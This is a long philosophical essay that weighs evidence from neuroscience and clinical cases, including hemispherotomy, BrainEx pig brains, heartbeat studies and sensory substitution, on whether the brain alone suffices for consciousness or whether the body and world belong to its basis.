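Thompson and Cosmelli argue that the chance brain would fall apart before anything happened if it consisted only of neurons. If it also includes blood vessels, supporting cells called glia, and the immune cells that affect mood and pain, it is no longer clear that the example is only about what philosophers mean by the brain. In either case, they see no scientific reason to expect it to have experiences. A stomach outside a body, they say, could go through all its usual internal changes without digesting anything.

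A brain-only theorist can accept that nobody will ever meet such a brain, because Block asks what suffices for an experience, and an arrangement can suffice even if it never occurs. Physical law allows the more generous version of the case, in which the brain appears in a warm bath with its vessels full of oxygenated blood. People typically stay conscious for several seconds after blood stops reaching the brain, so this brain would have time for an experience if a brain alone can have one. The stomach is a poor comparison unless one already accepts the enactive view. Digestion by definition involves food, but whether experience by definition involves interacting with the world is the point in dispute.

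The example wouldn't convince someone who doubts that the chance brain would feel anything. Physicists have a similar problem with friction. They can't remove it entirely, so they reduce it a little at a time and observe how a rolling ball behaves. Doctors and neuroscientists can look for a trend in the same way, using several cases in which the brain loses part of its connection with the body.

### People whose nerves stop working

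*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) begins with people whose brains still receive signals from their bodies but have lost control of most movement. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brain stem paralyses everything except blinking and vertical eye movements. These patients can hold conversations by blinking, so they are plainly conscious. Some lose even those movements, and there is no reason to think their experiences stop as a result.

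Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which inflammation damages the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, can isolate the brain further. A patient may become completely paralysed, lose most sensation and look brain-dead to a doctor at the bedside. In the early stages, recordings of brain activity look like those of someone awake, or are only slightly slower. Many patients report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations while they can still communicate. Those who recover tend to be confused and forgetful, but some remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

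These cases are evidence against the idea that every experience needs a working loop through the senses and muscles. They are weaker evidence against Thompson and Cosmelli's view, which counts hormones, the immune system and blood chemistry as part of the body's contribution, because all of these still reach the brain. The loss of sensation is also rarely complete.

Bayne, Seth and Massimini use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of experience that is not shaped by signals from the body or the world and cannot affect any movement. Someone who is dreaming or under ketamine doesn't qualify, because the brain can be reconnected and the person can describe the experience afterwards. The three candidates are brains outside the skull, surgically disconnected hemispheres, and organoids, which are small structures grown from stem cells that resemble parts of a developing brain. Some organoids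 produce waves like those in the brains of premature babies, but organoids have never been part of a creature known to have experiences.

### Pig brains after death

In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University came closer to building a vat than anyone had before. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* describes their system, BrainEx. The researchers isolated the brains of dead pigs above the lowest part of the brain stem and connected the main arteries to a pump that imitated a heartbeat. The machine added oxygen and filtered out waste, like a heart–lung machine joined to a dialysis machine. The fluid it pumped contained haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood, and drugs to protect the tissue, but no blood cells.

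The brains received nothing for the first four hours after death, and the machine then supplied them for six. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* treats these as real brains in vats. It reports that fewer cells died, the blood vessels responded again, the tissue used energy, and a small number of neurons that the researchers tested separately still had working connections. But there was no coordinated electrical activity across the brain.

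*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes the lack of organised electrical activity in the pig brains to rule out recovered consciousness. This lack of activity is good evidence that these pigs felt nothing, but poor evidence about what a brain can do alone because, as Bayne and colleagues point out, it might be explained by substances in the fluid that block neural activity. In earlier experiments without such blockers, researchers kept isolated guinea pig brains alive at low temperature, and electrical signals passed through chains of several neurons. Bayne and colleagues say that if someone ran the pig experiment without blockers at body temperature and found organised activity, the question of awareness would arise immediately.

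Later researchers did find electrical activity. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024), Guo, Yin and colleagues kept pig brains outside the body for six hours, using a machine to supply them with a warm fluid based on whole blood. In one group of five, the machine supplied only the brain. In another group of five, the circuit also included a working pig liver. The brains without a liver swelled, and the flow through one of their main arteries declined. Those with a liver had healthier neurons, less sign of injury and better electrical activity, although they had gone without blood for about 14 minutes at the start, compared with 10 for the others.

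Thompson and Cosmelli's engineering argument predicts this kind of result. The tank needed a heart and lungs, and it worked better once a liver was added. But a liver helps a brain by changing what is in the blood, so it is clearly an enabling condition, and this result is no reason to think that part of the pig's experience was in its liver. The electrical activity doesn't show that there was any experience, since brains under anaesthesia have it too.

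### Cortex that surgeons disconnect

Some children have epilepsy that drugs can't control and that starts in one badly damaged half of the brain. In a hemispherotomy, a surgeon cuts the connections between that hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull, with its blood supply. The child then relies on the other hemisphere, often without seizures. The disconnected hemisphere receives almost no signals, though it sometimes keeps the pathway for smell. It also can't control any movement, so the child can't report whether it has any experiences.

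In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, compared the brain waves of ten such children before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the rear part of one in the other three. The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after the operation. They were awake both times, with 19 electrodes on the scalp. The researchers excluded any stretch of recording with epileptic activity.

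They relied mainly on a measure called the spectral exponent. Slow brain waves usually carry more power than fast ones, and power is roughly proportional to frequency raised to this exponent. Waves at 1 cycle per second carry 10 times as much power as waves at 10 cycles per second if the exponent is −1, and 100 times as much if it is −2. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics.

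After surgery, the exponent fell on the disconnected side in all ten children but did not change significantly on the other side. The researchers compared these results with those of 44 children without neurological problems from an earlier study of waking and napping. The connected cortex resembled waking cortex. The disconnected cortex was between the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep, and nine of its ten values were outside the range for waking children. Before the operation, the same side had been between waking and light sleep.

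The state differs slightly from ordinary sleep. The slow waves were smaller and longer than in the sleeping children, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus produces. The healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections to the other one but did not slow down in the same way, so the loss of input from below the cortex probably causes the slowing. Experiments on animals fit this. Bayne and colleagues report that a 10 by 6 millimetre piece of isolated cortex produces a burst of activity only every 10 to 30 seconds, whereas a 30 by 20 millimetre piece settles into a slow rhythm of about one wave a second.

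Brain-scanning studies give more support to the idea of an island. In Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, the two children's isolated hemispheres had reduced blood flow but kept organised networks, and a computer classifier matched their activity with that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy volunteers. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people daydream or remember, by choosing a point in one of these areas and measuring where else in the brain activity rose and fell with it.

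Only eight of the isolated hemispheres were intact enough for this analysis, but the network appeared in the group as a whole. In healthy people, some areas outside the network become less active when the network becomes more active. This effect was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres, which the researchers took as a sign that any consciousness there would be reduced. They say the network is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

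The network may not even be necessary for awareness. Colombo and colleagues note that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences, and that it can persist in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma. Its presence in a disconnected hemisphere is therefore weak evidence of awareness. The slow waves are better evidence against awareness, but they aren't decisive. People woken from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep report no experience about 70 per cent of the time, but the rest of the time they do report something. Patients with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have large slow waves while they are awake and conscious.

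Even if the disconnected cortex has no experiences at all, that would not prove that brain tissue needs a body and a world to have them. The surgeon has also cut the cortex off from the thalamus and the brain stem, which are parts of the brain. Block includes both in the total neural correlate, and Merker thinks the brain stem is the main source of consciousness. The brain-only view says that a brain in the same state would have the same experience, and a sleeping hemisphere without its brain stem is not in the same state as an intact, waking brain.

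Bayne and colleagues point out that the missing input might have been only a cause of experience. In that case, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace it, and the cortex alone could be enough. But the activity below the cortex might itself be part of experience, and then no stimulation of the cortex could replace it. Either way, the minimal basis of experience would lie inside the brain.

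A hemisphere that had experiences would be much more informative than a silent one. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter from researchers in Liège, notes that Bayne, Seth and Massimini propose to look for islands of awareness by measuring how complex the activity is. Both Colombo's and Bauer's teams suggest doing this with magnetic pulses, as in the perturbational complexity index. The index's threshold has no clear meaning for isolated cortex, but if researchers came to accept a high score there as a sign of experience, nobody could maintain that all experience requires current interaction with the world through the senses and muscles. Thompson and Cosmelli could still say that the living body was part of the basis of experience, since the child's heart would be supplying the hemisphere with blood.

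## The living body as part of the basis of consciousness

Brain-only theorists regard the blood and hormones that still reach a disconnected hemisphere as only life support, like the pump and filters that supplied the pig brains. Several philosophers and neuroscientists think instead that regulating a living body is part of what it is to be conscious. Their claim is about creature consciousness, so they can accept that activity in the visual cortex determines whether the woman in the garden sees red or green, and still deny that a brain alone explains why she has any experience at all.

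### From keeping a body alive to being conscious

Thompson and Cosmelli give the fullest argument for this claim:

1. Whether a creature is conscious at all depends on structures deep in the brain that also help to keep its body alive.
2. These structures and the rest of the body regulate each other so closely that nobody can hold one side fixed while changing the other.
3. If two things can't be separated in explaining a process, both belong to the minimal basis of that process.
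4. So the minimal basis of creature consciousness is a living organism, not a brain.

The first premise rests on the evidence that damage to the upper brain stem can end consciousness. This region and the hypothalamus just above it also help control temperature, blood pressure and sleep. But neighbouring structures can do different jobs. Some people lose the automatic drive to breathe after damage lower in the brain stem and stay alert on a ventilator, so a person can lose some of the brain functions that keep the body alive without losing consciousness.

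Infection illustrates the second premise. Immune cells release signalling molecules that act on the brain, partly through the blood and partly through the vagus nerve, which links the brain stem to the heart, lungs and gut. In response, the brain raises the body's temperature and makes the person tired and miserable. It also prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which suppresses the immune cells. To explain why the patient feels wretched, a researcher has to trace these effects in both directions between body and brain.

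The third premise is the weakest. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and the supply of melted wax controls the size of the flame. Nobody can explain how the flame keeps going without mentioning the wax, but the solid wax lower down the candle is not part of the flame. The brain and the body could be related in the same way.

Thompson and Cosmelli claim only to have good explanatory grounds for their conclusion, which they present as a hypothesis to test against the brain-only view. They propose that a conscious creature is a self-sustaining system that includes "some crucial set" of neural and non-neural parts. They don't say which parts are crucial, so it is hard to know what loss would refute the hypothesis. If a patient stays conscious without a working heart, Thompson and Cosmelli can reply that the heart isn't in the set.

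### How much of the body

They draw on the work of Damasio, who thinks that the nervous system continually maps the state of the body. When the woman gets up from a garden bench, her blood pressure drops, sensors in her arteries signal the change, and her brain stem speeds up her heart. Damasio thinks that the structures that do this mapping also give her a minimal feeling of being a self, and that creature consciousness arises with that feeling.

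But a map of the body is still in the brain, so someone could accept everything Damasio says about the map and treat the body as its content, just as the rose is the content of a visual state. Damasio described an "as-if body loop", in which the brain puts its body maps into the state that a bodily change would have caused, without that change happening. This idea fits the brain-only view, but he also thinks it makes little biological sense to separate what the brain does from what the body does, which fits the opposing view.

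Evan Thompson's enactive account is harder to reconcile with this compromise. He and Cosmelli describe consciousness as "a life-regulation process of the whole organism". On this view, the regulation itself is the experience, and a map of it would be only one component.

The philosopher Robert Hanna (2011) argues in *Minding the Body* that human consciousness fills the living body "right out to the skin" and goes no further. In his view, only the whole animal is conscious, not its liver or stomach, but it is conscious in and through all its vital organs. An organ matters for what it can do, so an artificial heart would serve as well as a natural one.

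Hanna gives four reasons for thinking that the living body is part of the basis of consciousness. First, if a vital organ fails and nothing replaces it, the person dies and consciousness ends. Second, changes in organs other than the brain, such as an overactive thyroid or a surge of adrenaline, change what a person feels. Third, the gut does much to determine whether a person craves a plate of spaghetti, feels they have had enough or feels stuffed. Fourth, a person who touches something very hot pulls their hand away before their brain has processed the burn, and Hanna thinks the movement already feels like something to them.

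Patients die when their livers fail, which shows that the liver is necessary for staying alive, and blood flow is necessary in the same sense. The thyroid and the gut clearly influence experience, but they may be only causes of it rather than part of its basis. Hanna compares the brain to a chief executive who signs every decision while the shareholders really make it. The comparison works for control, but a rose also controls what the woman sees, and Hanna does not want to include the rose in the basis of consciousness. He excludes outside causes like the rose by requiring an integrated living system that is both necessary and sufficient for a consciousness like ours. Brain-only theorists deny that the whole body is necessary in that sense, so the requirement restates the disagreement.

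The reflex would be better evidence if it were conscious, but it runs mainly through the spinal cord, which is part of the central nervous system, and Clark's version of the brain-only view already allows for that. Moreover, after a complete break in the spinal cord, a person's leg may still jerk away from a pinprick while the person reports feeling nothing. Hanna could say that a feeling occurs below the break and never reaches the part of the person that speaks, but then no report could be evidence against his view.

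Hanna does believe in experiences that people fail to notice. On his account, every mental state is conscious in some way, even if the person isn't reflecting on it. Someone who drives a car and drinks coffee while thinking hard about philosophy still feels the wheel and the cup. An amnesiac woman refused to shake hands with a doctor who had once pricked her with a pin, although she couldn't recall the pinprick. Hanna thinks she consciously felt something familiar about the doctor.

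Hanna also uses this distinction to answer Clark's argument that muscles and organs are too slow to take part in experience. He accepts this for reflective experience, which depends on fast brain processes, but proposes that a slower, unreflective kind occurs throughout the body. The driver and the amnesiac don't support that proposal, because their skills and habits also depend on the brain. Even if every habit is conscious, none of Hanna's examples shows that the experience extends beyond the nervous system.

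### Consciousness and life

Anil Seth ties consciousness to life rather than to a boundary such as the skin. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he uses the term "biological naturalism" differently from Searle, to mean that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth begins with the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and reducing the errors in those predictions. Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees, but sensors in the body register 38. The brain can raise its estimate, just as it would revise its guess on seeing that a distant bush is really a dog. Or it can keep 37 as a target and make the person sweat until the sensors register 37. Seth thinks predictions about the inside of the body mostly work in the second way, because their function is to keep the creature alive. He uses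 this to explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas visual experiences have shapes and positions.

He traces the same process down to single cells with a mathematical idea called the free energy principle. The surprise of a signal *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is how probable the signal is for that kind of creature. A signal with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Creatures can't calculate this directly, but they can reduce a quantity that is never smaller than it:

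free energy = surprise + (a penalty, never below zero, for the error in the creature's own model)

The long-run average of surprise is entropy, a measure of disorder. A creature that keeps its free energy low therefore tends to stay in the narrow range of states in which it can survive. Seth suggests that this connects perception with metabolism, the chemistry by which cells continually rebuild their own parts. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, in which case their signalling can't be separated from their upkeep.

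Seth distinguishes two versions of his view. The modest one is that nobody can understand human experience without considering that people are living organisms. The stronger one is that experience itself depends on living material. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

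Neither version settles whether the brain alone is enough for consciousness. Neurons are living cells, so a brain kept alive by a pump would still be living tissue. Someone could agree with Seth that only living things have experiences and still hold that the living thing that has them is the brain. To include the heart and the glands, Seth needs his claim that experience serves to regulate a body. But a process can regulate something that isn't part of it, as a thermostat regulates a room.

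Seth thinks that artificial intelligence is unlikely to become conscious on its present course, and that a conscious machine would have to be "in some relevant sense alive". Simulating a rainstorm on a computer makes nothing wet, and simulating a brain would produce experience only if experience were a kind of computation. Functionalists who think it is one can reply, as a commenter does in the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, that a simulated calculator really does add. They also ask what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that had the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour would never change, so it would be strange if the experience faded. Seth answers that such parts may be impossible to make, because what neurons do depends on their chemistry. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by spreading through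 cell membranes. This is a good reason to doubt that a perfect replacement is possible, but a functionalist can say that a less exact one might be enough, and nobody knows how exact it would have to be.

### Heartbeats and faint stimuli

If the brain's monitoring of the body contributes to experience, differences in that monitoring should accompany differences in what people perceive. Researchers can look for these differences in the brain's response to the heartbeat. Each beat probably excites pressure sensors in the walls of the heart and large arteries, and their signals travel to the brain stem, the thalamus and several parts of the cortex. Researchers measure the resulting activity, called the heartbeat-evoked response, by averaging recordings of brain activity around many heartbeats.

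*The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention* (Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 17 people looked at a mark on a screen. The mark turned red, and after a variable delay a striped patch appeared, so faint that people saw it on some trials and missed it on others. On trials with no patch, participants reported one only 2.6 per cent of the time. The researchers measured the brain's response to heartbeats between the warning and the patch. It was larger before patches that people went on to see, in one area at the front of the brain near the midline and another towards the back on the right.

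Differences in this response accounted for 5 to 10 percentage points in how often people saw the patch, about the same as the effect of directing attention to the right place in the group's earlier work. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues propose that the brain gets a point of view, the "I" in "I saw it", from monitoring the organs. They also report that the brain responded differently to heartbeats depending on whether people's wandering thoughts were about themselves.

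The researchers measured no difference in heart rate, blood pressure or breathing before patches that people saw and patches they missed. It was the brain's response that predicted seeing, as a brain-only theorist would expect. The researchers call their evidence correlational, and it can't show whether a person needs a heart to have a point of view, because every participant's heart was beating throughout.

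Touch gives a different result. Al, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials*, gave 37 people weak electrical pulses on a finger in 800 of 960 trials. This time, people noticed fewer pulses after a larger response to the heartbeat. To find out why, the researchers separated two reasons for saying "yes" less often, using the rate of correct detections (*H*) and of false alarms (*F*):

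sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. Suppose a person detects 50 per cent of the pulses and gives false alarms on 8 per cent of the empty trials. The sensitivity is 1.41 and the criterion 0.70. If detections fall to 40 per cent and false alarms to 5 per cent, the sensitivity hardly changes, at 1.39, but the criterion rises to 0.95. The person distinguishes pulses from nothing about as well as before but is more reluctant to report one. Al and colleagues found this pattern after large heartbeat responses, whereas in the visual experiment sensitivity rose and the criterion stayed the same. A larger heartbeat response therefore can't simply mean more of whatever makes a creature conscious.

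People also detected 52.4 per cent of the pulses that arrived while the heart was relaxing and 49.5 per cent of those that arrived while it was contracting, and this time the difference was in sensitivity. So the heart does affect perception, by about three percentage points. According to *The Mind From Within*, a review of research on the organs and the mind, people also find it harder to see things that flash in time with their heartbeats, but this effect disappears after damage to the front part of the insula. If the heart influences sight only through the insula, it acts as a cause, in the way that light acts on sight through the visual cortex.

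Young, Ericson and Schooler (2026), in *I sync, therefore I am*, review similar findings for breathing and the slow electrical rhythm of the stomach. They begin with a patient, quoted by William James, who could barely feel his heart or his breath and said, "I do not feel myself alive". Because disturbing the body's rhythms changes experience, they conclude that a brain in a body differs in kind from a brain in a vat, though they allow that the latter could well be conscious. James's patient also supports the weaker conclusion, since he had lost a feeling that normally accompanies experience but was conscious enough to describe the loss.

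### When the connections to the body fail

James thought an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. If he was right, people whose brains receive fewer signals from the body should feel less emotion. In 1966, George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paralysed, published interviews with 25 men with spinal injuries. They reported less anger, fear and sexual excitement than before, and men with higher injuries reported a greater loss. One man called what remained "a mental kind of anger". But many of the men said they wept more easily.

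Later studies did not find so large an effect. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues compared people who had spinal injuries with wheelchair users who still had normal sensation and with people who had no disability. Those with spinal injuries also reported strong emotions, and often said that their fear was stronger than before. In 1991 Bob Bermond and colleagues asked 37 patients to compare episodes of fear and anger from before and after their injuries. The patients described weaker bodily disturbance but no general loss of feeling. These comparisons depend on memories that may be years old, and injury gives people new reasons to be afraid. Even so, patients with spinal injuries had experiences in all the studies, and the results differ on how intense some of those experiences were.

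A spinal injury doesn't isolate the brain from the body, because the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, the face keeps its feeling, and hormones still arrive in the blood. In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease, the nerves that adjust the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, so a frightening event no longer makes the heart race. Hugo Critchley and colleagues found in 2001 that these patients' emotions were slightly blunted. In 2004 another team, which also included Critchley, found that they matched healthy people at recognising emotions in faces and at a gambling task that is supposed to depend on gut feelings. The patients do often lose consciousness when they stand up, but this happens because their blood pressure falls and the brain runs short of oxygen.

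People with locked-in syndrome can move little except their eyes, so they are missing most of the loop between brain and muscles. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 65 such patients, of whom 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. The patients were members of a support association who chose to answer, so the proportion may not hold for others. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues take locked-in patients as evidence that signals from moving limbs can't be what gives a person a point of view, which is one reason they look to the heart and gut instead.

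The heart isn't essential either. In 2011, surgeons at the Texas Heart Institute replaced a dying man's heart with two pumps that moved his blood in a continuous stream. He had no pulse, yet he woke up, talked to his family and lived for about five weeks. The pumps did replace the heart's work of moving blood, as Hanna can point out, but they gave his brain no heartbeat to monitor. If consciousness required one, he should not have woken.

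Tallon-Baudry and colleagues point out that signals from the heart reach the brain by several routes, through two cranial nerves, the spinal cord, the skin of the chest and perhaps the blood vessels in the brain, and that no patient is likely to lose them all. So a defender of the bodily view can say that each route is dispensable as long as others remain. But then consciousness should weaken as more routes are lost, and the patients with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome who remembered being vividly conscious had lost most of theirs. Their bodies still affected their brains mainly through the chemistry of the blood, which a machine could in principle supply.

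### Cells that change with experience

Prinz leaves the body out of the basis of consciousness partly because no known cells outside the brain vary with experience in content and timing. He adds that every part of the body that people can feel is represented in the brain, and that damage to the area representing it removes the feeling. A feeling can also outlast the body part, as with phantom limbs.

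The argument is strong for particular experiences. A stomach ache varies with what the stomach is doing, but people can also have such sensations when a surgeon stimulates the insula and the stomach is doing nothing unusual. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that the subjects of such experiments were already conscious, but this point concerns creature consciousness rather than particular experiences. Whatever makes a creature conscious would not need to match any content, since it would be present whatever the creature saw or felt.

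Prinz's test can't settle the matter, and some cells outside the brain pass a looser one. A severe lack of thyroid hormone can cause a coma, so the activity of thyroid cells makes a difference to whether a person is conscious. But a patient whose thyroid has been destroyed can take the hormone as a tablet, and few people would call the tablet part of the patient's consciousness. The hormone works by acting on cells, including brain cells. The thyroid is an enabling condition for consciousness, like the heart and lungs.

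To show that an organ outside the brain is a constituent of consciousness, researchers would need a case in which the organ's activity and the person's consciousness both changed while the brain's state stayed the same. Nobody has reported such a case. On the present evidence, these organs cause or alter many experiences, especially hunger, nausea and emotion, and are enabling conditions for any experience.

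Thompson and Cosmelli have a better case for including the non-neural parts of the brain itself. Glia and immune cells may well belong to the minimal basis of experience alongside neurons. A brain-only theorist can accept that, because the view rules out only what lies outside the brain and central nervous system.

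## Perception as skilled activity in the world

Seeing takes some effort, whereas a liver works without its owner doing anything. The woman in the garden turns her head towards the rose, moves her eyes over it several times a second and leans in for a closer look. On the sensorimotor theory of perception, seeing is this kind of exploration. If that is right, the rose and the muscles that move her eyes are more plausible parts of the minimal basis of her experience than her liver is.

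### What makes seeing different from hearing

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and Noë ask why signals from the eye lead to seeing and signals from the ear lead to hearing, when both reach the brain as electrical pulses. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller attributed the difference to each sense having its own nerves, and neuroscientists now add that these nerves lead to different parts of the cortex. O'Regan and Noë think this only tells us where the activity is and doesn't explain why activity in one place should feel like seeing.

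They imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic by remote control. A sea monster has scrambled the cable, so the lights, dials and levers on the control panel no longer do what they used to. The engineers can still work out which signal is which by moving the levers and watching how the panel changes. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position. They call the rules by which stimulation changes with movement sensorimotor contingencies, and each sense has its own set:

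| What the person does | Sight | Hearing | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks | The image goes blank | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Walks towards an object | Its image expands | Its sound gets louder | Nothing changes before contact |
| Turns the head | The image shifts across the retina | The delay between the two ears changes | Little changes |

Other rules depend on the object. A coin casts a round image when it faces the eye and an elliptical one when it tilts. One patient born blind with cataracts was surprised after surgery that a round coin could change shape so much. According to the theory, seeing that the coin is round consists in having a practical grasp of such changes. The same idea explains why someone holding a bottle feels a whole bottle, although the hand touches only parts of it. The person is ready for what the hand would feel if it slid up to the neck.

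O'Regan and Noë call this practical grasp mastery. It is a skill, like riding a bicycle, and few people could state its rules. To perceive something, a person must also be using that mastery at the time, since everyone has mastered the rules for thousands of things they are not looking at. To be fully aware of it, they must also use what they perceive in thinking and planning. A driver deep in conversation, for example, may steer by the car ahead without noticing that it is red.

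The theory could mean that experience depends on moving, or that it depends on knowing how things would change if one moved. If it depends on moving, the patients with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome who remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed are counterexamples. If it depends on know-how, they are not, but the know-how may be entirely in the brain, just as a pianist still has the skill when the piano is locked. Someone who thinks the brain alone produces experience could then accept most of the theory as an account of what the relevant neurons do.

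### Seeing with the skin

The theory's best-known evidence comes from work that Paul Bach-y-Rita, an American neuroscientist, began before the theory existed. In 1969 he and his colleagues described a device for blind people in which a television camera controlled 400 vibrators in the back of a dental chair. Bright parts of the scene made the matching vibrators buzz. Later versions used a camera on the head and a small grid of electrodes on the tongue.

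At first, users felt only a pattern on the skin. After practice, sometimes for just a few minutes, they began to describe objects at a distance in front of them, with one partly hiding another. Clark mentions that users would duck when someone threw a ball towards their head. But the change happened only if they controlled the camera themselves. When the camera stayed still or somebody else moved it, they still felt only touch.

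In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë argue that these results occur because the camera follows the same rules as the eye. A ball 20 centimetres wide fills about 3 degrees of the view from 4 metres, 6 degrees from 2 metres and 11 degrees from 1 metre, and the patch of buzzing skin grows in the same proportions as an image on the retina would. Turning the camera left shifts the pattern right, and an opaque object moving in front of the ball hides it. Ordinary touch doesn't follow these rules. Hurley and Noë conclude that the users' experience becomes at least like vision, although the signals still arrive through the skin.

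The evidence for this comes mostly from reports by small numbers of users. It is good evidence that people can perceive distant things through their skin, but weaker evidence that doing so feels like seeing. The images had no colour, and users could still feel the vibrations if they paid attention.

O'Regan (2013), in *Rewired animals and sensory substitution*, describes a result that casts doubt on the second claim. Ron Kupers and colleagues trained people who had been blind from an early age to use the tongue device to tell shapes and movements apart. When the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex, the participants felt tingling on the tongue. If training had made their experience visual, one might expect flashes of light instead. A sensorimotor theorist can answer that nobody explores a magnetic pulse, so the rules of vision don't apply to it.

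### Ferrets that respond to light with their auditory cortex

William James predicted that if someone could swap the nerves from the eye and the ear, we would hear the lightning and see the thunder. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came close to testing this by redirecting nerve fibres from the eye in newborn ferrets so that the signals reached the auditory cortex. As the animals grew, this area developed a map of the visual field and clusters of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex normally does.

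In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested how rewired ferrets perceived light. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained each ferret to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds, using stimuli that only the normal hemisphere processed. When they then showed lights to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. After the researchers removed the auditory cortex, the animals behaved as though blind to those lights.

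A ferret that heard the light as a sound should have given the other response, so James's prediction seems to be wrong. But Hurley and Noë report Block's objection that the auditory cortex might have come to guide responses to light without any change in how its activity felt to the ferret. Hurley and Noë therefore put more weight on evidence from people who have been blind from an early age. These people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and magnetic pulses applied there make them misread it and feel missing or extra dots. In sighted people, similar pulses disturb vision but don't affect touch.

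In his 2009 book *Out of Our Heads*, Noë drew a much stronger conclusion from the ferrets, that experience can change while the neural activity underlying it stays the same. The blog post *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) points out that the surgery does change the structure of the rewired cortex. This objection is right, since the map and the clusters of cells are the kind of neural difference that Noë's reading rules out. The experiment shows that it doesn't much matter which piece of cortex is used, but how the cortex is organised may matter a great deal.

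O'Regan more cautiously claims that the cortex's reorganisation allows the ferret to see but isn't what seeing consists in. A writer feels the roughness of the paper at the tip of the pen as soon as the pen touches it. In the rubber hand illusion, people come within minutes to feel touches on a fake hand. O'Regan thinks the brain can't rewire itself that quickly, so he looks for the cause in the new pattern of interaction. But brain activity can change in a fraction of a second without any rewiring, as it does in binocular rivalry. The speed of these effects is evidence against slow rewiring as their cause, but not against other neural explanations.

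### Goggles that swap left and right

Goggles that reverse left and right change how the view shifts as the wearer moves, without changing any nerves. The wearer sees their right hand on the left, and the world seems to swing around whenever they turn their head. In 1962 the psychologist James Taylor described a man who wore such goggles during a long and demanding training programme. At one stage the man saw an object on the wrong side and a ghostly copy of it on the correct side. According to Taylor, things eventually looked the right way round, but this happened piece by piece, depending on what the man had practised. After a lot of cycling, buildings looked correct, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed until he practised reading.

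Charles Harris, another psychologist, thought that vision doesn't adapt at all. On his account, the wearer's sense of where their limbs are changes to match the reversed image, so the right hand comes to feel as if it were on the left. The reversed scene then becomes familiar, as mirror writing does with practice, and the wearer mistakes this familiarity for normality.

Hurley and Noë reply that such a person would make odd mistakes, such as moving a wedding ring to the wrong hand, unless a second illusion cancelled the first. They say that if the two illusions cancel so completely that the wearer's skills are normal, the experience is normal too. Someone who thinks experience can differ while skills stay the same has no reason to accept this, and Hurley and Noë acknowledge that their prediction would be hard to check.

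Later evidence favours Harris, at least for goggles that turn the world upside down. In 1999 David Linden and colleagues followed four people who wore them for six to ten days. All four learned to move around well, but none said that the world looked upright again. The researchers also tested them with shaded discs, which look like bumps or dents depending on whether the light seems to come from above. The participants' answers showed that they still saw the discs upside down. Their skills had adapted but their visual experience apparently had not, which is a problem for a theory that explains visual experience by such skills. A sensorimotor theorist could reply that ten days wasn't long enough.

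### Why an experience is visual

Hurley and Noë's main argument concerns explanation. They set aside the question of why there is any experience at all, and ask why a given experience is visual and not auditory:

1. Activity in the same part of the cortex can go with different kinds of experience, as in blind readers of Braille.
2. So the location of the activity doesn't explain why an experience is visual.
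3. The sense organ doesn't explain it either, because camera users have vision-like experiences through the skin.
4. What ordinary sight and camera use have in common is the way stimulation changes with movement.
5. Once someone understands that pattern, it makes sense that the experience is like seeing.

They deny that a scientist looking only at neurons could understand why an experience is visual. But they don't conclude that experience is outside the head, and they say their account is compatible with experience supervening on the brain.

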